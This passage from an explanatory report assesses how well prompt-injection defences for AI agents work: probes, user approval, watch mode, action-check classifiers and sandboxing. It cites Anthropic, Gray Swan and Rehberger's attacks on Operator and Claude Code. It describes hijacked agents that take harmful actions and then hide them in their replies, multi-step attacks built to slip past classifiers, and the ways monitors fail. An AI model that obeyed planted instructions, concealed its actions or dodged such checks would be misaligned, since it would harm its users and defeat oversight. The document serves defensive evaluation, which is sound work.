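Anthropic reported the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second figure measures how many situations a persistent attacker could eventually exploit. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it acts.

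| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% | 3.75% | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 6.04% | 3.82% | 7 | 7 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 | 3 |
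| Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.39% | 0.43% | 1 | 1 |

Most of the improvement came from moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, rather than from adding probes. With thinking on, about 200 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 15 against Opus 5. Adding probes to Opus 5 reduced this to about 7. With thinking off, successes against Opus 5 went from 11 without probes to 12 with them, a difference Anthropic reasonably treats as noise.

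The probes lowered the share of successful attempts in six of the seven configurations, but they reduced the number of broken scenarios only for Mythos 5. They made attackers try more times but usually didn't keep a persistent one out. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise against the exact situation they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught.

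Without probes, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5 percent of the 200 attempts succeeded. A company whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the 0.54 percent average.

Probes did better in a coding test of 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. With thinking on, they lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 percent and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. Against Opus 4.8, the success rate fell from 7.03 to 2.09 percent. But the test was easier for the newer model, because Shade had developed its coding attacks against earlier models. The probes barely helped Mythos 5. The attack success rate fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

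These figures don't measure the probes' recall, because when an attack succeeds with probes on, the probe may have missed the planted text, or Claude may have received a warning and followed the text anyway. A developer would fix the first failure by improving the probe and the second by improving Claude's response to the warning. Anthropic's results also don't include a false-alarm rate for the probes, so we can't estimate how many of the probes' warnings would be real, as we did for Operator's monitor.

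### How a harder test changed the picture

Anthropic's tests of its browser extension show how much a detector's apparent quality depends on the attacks used. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1 percent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with its new safeguards. The attacker in that test combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic said that even 1 percent was a meaningful risk and that it had not solved the problem.

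Anthropic later retired this test because no attack in it succeeded against its newer models, even without probes. It replaced the attacks with stronger ones from professional red-teamers. In the new test, attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6 percent of the time without extra safeguards, and 16.7 percent of the time with probes and the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards prevented only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

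The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because the November results were for Claude without extended thinking and Anthropic has since changed how it grades attacks. But these differences seem unlikely to explain most of the jump from 1 to almost 17 percent. The simplest explanation is that the model and its probes worked well against familiar techniques and badly against skilled people trying new ones.

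Anthropic has since trained its probes to recognise more kinds of attack, and the model has also improved. In the new test, 3.8 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded once Anthropic added both probes and a check on Claude's actions.

### What a public competition found

Gray Swan also ran a public competition with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, offering $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

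The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. In each, the participant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or web page. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much. Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their separate filters, so the results show how well the models recognised attacks without a monitor or probe.

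In most scenarios, an attack won only if the agent took a harmful action and then wrote a final reply that concealed it, because the reply is often the only part a user reads. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model scored the reply. This makes the competition one of the few large tests of whether a hijacked agent reveals that it has been hijacked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply met the scenario's requirements in about 53 percent of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action far less often, and when it did, its reply met the requirements only about 24 percent of the time.

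Some scenarios required a reply to give a particular false explanation as well as stay silent about the attack, so a reply could fail without alerting the user. The share of replies with a useful warning is therefore probably below three in four for Opus 4.5 and below about half for Gemini.

Even so, the reply looks like a better signal here than in Lan and colleagues' experiment, where the final answer rarely revealed the attack. It is still unreliable, especially since any warning it contains comes after the action.

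The Claude models that were harder to hijack were also more likely to fail the reply test when an attack worked. Haiku 4.5 passed the test in about 42 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 37 percent and Opus 4.5 in 24 percent. This pattern did not hold across other companies' models, so a buyer can't assume that a robust model's replies will also be honest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest looking for concealed attacks in a model's written reasoning or internal activations, but leave open whether this would work. Microsoft has developed a detector called TaskTracker that analyses a model's internal states instead of its text.

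The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. An attack sometimes failed the second time, even on the model where it had first worked. So if an investigator shows a suspicious page to the same assistant and nothing happens, the page may still be harmful. Repeating the test several times and reading the page's text directly would give better evidence.

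Only 44 attacks in the rerun set had worked on Opus 4.5, but they were unusually powerful, succeeding 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. A provider with a robust model may therefore learn more from the few attacks that succeed against it than from thousands that succeed against a weaker one, and sharing those few would help other companies.

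Some of the successful texts were also nearly identical. One group of 63, with only small differences in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers can therefore reuse a text widely with few changes, but a scanner given one of these texts as an example has a fair chance of recognising the others.

### The benchmark built from the competition

Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. Anthropic used it to compare Claude with other companies' models. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts:

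| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Muse Spark was the most robust model from another company, at 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may have included some, so the comparison may have put Claude at a disadvantage. But Anthropic trains its models on a growing collection of attacks and takes part in Gray Swan's competitions, so this kind of test may suit Claude better than an unfamiliar one would.

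The figures for 15 attempts matter because an attacker can plant text in many places, or change it and try again. Even an agent that resists 99.8 percent of single attempts gives attackers many chances if it reads thousands of outside documents a day. These results date from July, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The system card for two of them, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection.

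OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. The gaps in OpenAI's results are small, and the two tests used different attacks and measures. But a company choosing the safest of the three would pick Luna based on OpenAI's results and Sol based on Gray Swan's, so it would do well to test the models on its own tasks.

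## How well checks on actions work before they run

Some planted instructions get past every detector that reads incoming content, but a product can still try to prevent harm just before the assistant acts. It can ask the user to approve the action, make the user watch it, have a classifier compare it with the user's request, or confine the machine so that the action can do little damage.

### Asking the user

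OpenAI relied heavily on the user's approval when it released Operator in January 2025. It sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could undo them. It designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that needed it.

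Asking the user to confirm actions clearly helps with accidental mistakes. Without any safeguards, OpenAI's model made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks, and five of them were hard to reverse or potentially severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut this risk by about 90 percent. Attacks are harder to handle, because the attacker has hijacked the same model that decides whether to ask.

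Rehberger tested Operator while it was a research preview. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* reports that Operator's checks tended to appear just before a dangerous action. In one run, a hijacked Operator had already typed the attacker's text into a form when it asked whether to submit it. Asking then can still prevent the harm, but the user gets no warning earlier in the hijack. In other tests, Rehberger got Operator to leak private profile details from sites where the user was signed in.

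Many of the warnings were also too vague for users to judge. The best one described exactly what was about to happen and why, but most warned only that websites might contain instructions that conflicted with the user's, without identifying the site or text responsible. A user who had just asked for a harmless task would have had little basis for refusing.

Even a detailed confirmation question can mislead if the attacker influences its wording. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that the confirmation dialog is the user's only view of what the agent is about to do, yet many proposed designs fill it with text from the model or the web page. It proposes building the dialog from the action itself and checking, just before the action runs, that it is still the one the user approved. This would have helped with Operator's claim that a user had requested a survey, because the dialog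 would have shown the link instead of the model's description of it.

Microsoft is trying a variation in which a computer-use agent sends its questions to a person the company has chosen in advance. That person may know more about security than the user, but probably knows less about what the user wanted.

### Approval by habit

People who see many requests tend to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they read something closely.

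Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

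Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

People without a software background did better, though not well, in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the actions that overreached. Of these participants, 88.2 percent let the agent call the airport to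 confirm a flight, while 20.6 percent let it announce their trip publicly. The experiment had no attacker, but the pattern suggests that people would be most likely to approve an action from a planted instruction if it looked helpful.

In another version, a model handled some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant, who made the final decision. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, but participants approved 46.1 percent of them.

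Letting people set rules in advance didn't help either. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Habit also builds up over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22 percent. The change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects, which makes better code a less likely explanation.

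*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which works only if they notice the problem in time.

The approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

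According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear users down with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A sudden run of approval requests could therefore itself be a warning sign, although a complicated task would also produce such a run.

### Making the user watch

Operator also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they came back. This kept someone there while a private message was on the screen, but it couldn't check whether they were paying attention or would recognise an attack.

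Most people don't recognise one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised, in most scenarios with planted instructions. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip. Each participant completed three and then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual. The results depended on the kind of warning they had received:

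| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

These figures overstate how many people noticed a problem, because they include those who answered "unsure". With only the notice at the start, 2.7 percent could correctly describe what had happened. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but detection was poor overall. Even when an alert stopped the task and required a response, three in four participants reported nothing unusual afterwards.

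The alert worked best when the result was easy to check. It raised detection from 9.8 to 50 percent in a web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent in the email task. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings made them trust the system more. Every participant worked with a compromised agent, so the study doesn't show how often people would have been suspicious for no reason.

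*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did include correct results for comparison. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made hidden errors. Those who missed the hidden errors were often highly confident, so asking users whether everything went well is a poor way to find a hijack.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied manipulative web page designs such as terms hidden far down a page, offers better evidence for watching. People supervising an agent were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which they could do without understanding the attack. But they were also less aware of the manipulation, because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

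Outside experiments, few people watch an agent for long. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring in real time and mostly reviewed the finished work, which is too late to prevent a leak. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because it took too much time or attention. One said that following the reasoning too closely defeats the purpose of having an agent.

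### Letting a classifier decide

An action check is a classifier that compares the assistant's next action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match. It doesn't get tired, and it can act in the short gap between a command and its effect. Claude Code and Claude in Chrome use this kind of check as part of what Anthropic calls auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans.

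According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check reads the user's messages and the actions Claude has requested, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files Claude has read. Text on a page therefore can't reach the check directly, and a hijacked Claude can't use its explanations to persuade the check to approve an action. Greshake and colleagues proposed this separation in 2023.

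If a file told Claude to send passwords to an outside address, the check's input would not include the file, but it would include Claude's attempt to send passwords without the user having asked. However, the check can't always determine where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the check can't determine whether Claude found the number in a genuine list or made it up.

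Some low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder, skip the check. The rest go through a fast filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again, this time reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

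Fifty-two cases is a small sample, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. A false alarm usually means one retry. This matters in long sessions because, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, 200 checked actions would have about a 55 percent chance of producing at least one.

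Each block also gives investigators a new but weak signal. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But at the published false-alarm rate, about 10 percent of sessions with around 26 checked actions each would include a block even if nobody had attempted anything dangerous. A block followed by another attempt to reach the same unrequested goal would be better evidence of a hijack.

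Published miss rates vary enormously with the test:

| Test of the action check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude going too far | 17% | 0.4%, measured on separate real traffic |
| 1,000 simulated data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4%, measured on separate real traffic |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not published |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not published |
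| 253 actions following ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and its overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improved version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks used to produce it.

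BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the stress test that produced the 81 percent figure. The testers varied how risky each task was and how much an action could affect. Part of the high miss rate came from actions that skip the classifier by design. Among the 160 actions of the kind it reviews, the classifier still missed 70.3 percent of those it should have blocked, and it blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. The test used an older Claude model and no attacker, but it suggests that the 17 percent figure should not be applied to vague instructions.

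### Why an attacker has to beat two layers

Auto mode combines the action check with the probes that scan incoming content. To succeed, a planted instruction must either go undetected by the probes or influence Claude despite their warning. It must then lead Claude to choose an action that the check classifies as both safe and in line with the user's request. This second step is difficult because the check's input excludes the planted text.

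Suppose, for illustration, that the probe and the check would each stop nine in ten attacks on their own. Together they would let through one in 100, but only if attacks that fool the probe are no more likely than others to fool the check. An attacker who makes both the text and the actions look routine may get past both.

In July 2026, Anthropic tested the combination in 129 browser scenarios with attacks by professional red-teamers, who made ten attempts in each. These are the results with thinking on:

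| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, probes and action check | Scenarios broken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11, then 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81, then 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71, then 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9, then 0 |

About 400 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with them. This is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the improvement for Opus 5, where fewer than 50 attacks succeeded without them. The safeguards made the most vulnerable models about as safe as the most robust ones, at least against these attacks.

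Anthropic didn't report results for each layer separately, so it isn't clear which contributed most. It also gave no false-alarm rate for this test, and a check that blocked every action would have stopped every attack too. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but an attacker could still succeed in about 2 percent of similar ones.

In August, Anthropic reported that 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded against another model, Fable 5, with both layers on. It checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

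In a separate test that month, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This provides weaker evidence about auto mode than the earlier test, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average without extra safeguards, leaving almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

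### When every step looks harmless

Later in August 2026, Rehberger got Claude Code to run his code on a test machine after a request to summarise a web page. The attack used a series of steps that each looked harmless. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he was using Opus 5 in auto mode and succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of runs. He tested three variants five times each, so those rates mean three or four successes out of five. That is enough to show that the attack was repeatable, but too few runs to tell precisely how often it would work.

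Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier ...". Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and had advised people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes.

Willison accepted a reader's objection that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never mistakenly followed malicious instructions from the site. He called it a "confused environment attack" instead. A probe that looks for planted instructions may find none in such an attack, and the action check is also less likely to catch it if every action seems to serve the user's request.

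This result is compatible with the zeros in Anthropic's tests, because Trajectory Labs used attacks that its testers had optimised against an older Claude model, while Rehberger designed his for the product he was attacking.

### Confining the machine

Rehberger argues that the real protection is isolation, which limits what an action can do even if no one recognises it as dangerous. After the August report, Willison passed on advice to run unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep home folders, access keys and cloud passwords out of their reach.

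Isolation can also produce unusually clear warning signals. If an agent is allowed to contact only three addresses, a blocked request to a fourth stands out, although a missing software package could also cause such a request.

Isolation conflicts with the access that useful agents need. Anthropic describes it as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the separation. A strict sandbox suits an agent that edits code in a local folder much better than one that answers email.

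Isolation also doesn't protect accounts that the agent can use. Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers rather than on the user's computer, but Rehberger could still make it leak details from sites where the user was signed in. For an agent like that, separate accounts with little in them would protect the user more than a separate machine.

### The four choices applied to the 2024 log

In October 2024, Claude opened Rehberger's page, downloaded a program, made it executable and ran it. Each safeguard would have had a different opportunity to stop this, assuming that the user had asked Claude only to open the page:

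| Safeguard | Where it could have stepped in | What it would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | Before the download, the permission change or the launch | That the program came from an unknown site and the page had asked for it |
| Making the user watch | At any time between the page loading and the launch | That this page called for supervision |
| Action check | At the permission change or the launch, and possibly at the download | The user's exact request and what each click did |
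| Confining the machine | When the program contacted Rehberger's server | Which addresses the task required |

A confirmation dialog would have been more useful if it were built from the command and the browser's download record, because it could then have named the file and the site it came from. If Claude had written the confirmation, it might have repeated the page's description of the program.

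Operator's version of watch mode might never have started on Rehberger's page. It was meant for sites where a mistake could expose private information, and his page was an unfamiliar site with nothing private on it. Requiring supervision on every unfamiliar site would have covered this case, but would also have interrupted a lot of ordinary browsing.

The action check could have compared the request with Claude's commands. Opening a page doesn't require making a program executable, so the mismatch was plain once Claude tried to do that. The download would have been harder to judge because Claude clicked a link, and a click gives only a screen position unless the check has access to what was on the screen. Claude Code's check doesn't read tool outputs, so a similar check for computer use would need some other trusted record of what Claude had clicked.

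Network rules could probably have blocked only the downloaded program's connection to Rehberger's server, and only if that server was at a different address from the page. The user wanted to visit the page, so the machine's owner would have had to allow its site, and that would probably have allowed the download too.

An action check looks more promising than network rules for stopping the destructive command in HiddenLayer's PDF. Anthropic's current check has a rule against irreversible destruction and is instructed to judge what a command really does, however it is written, so it has a reasonable chance of catching the disguised deletion. A person asked to approve the same command would have needed to decode it first.
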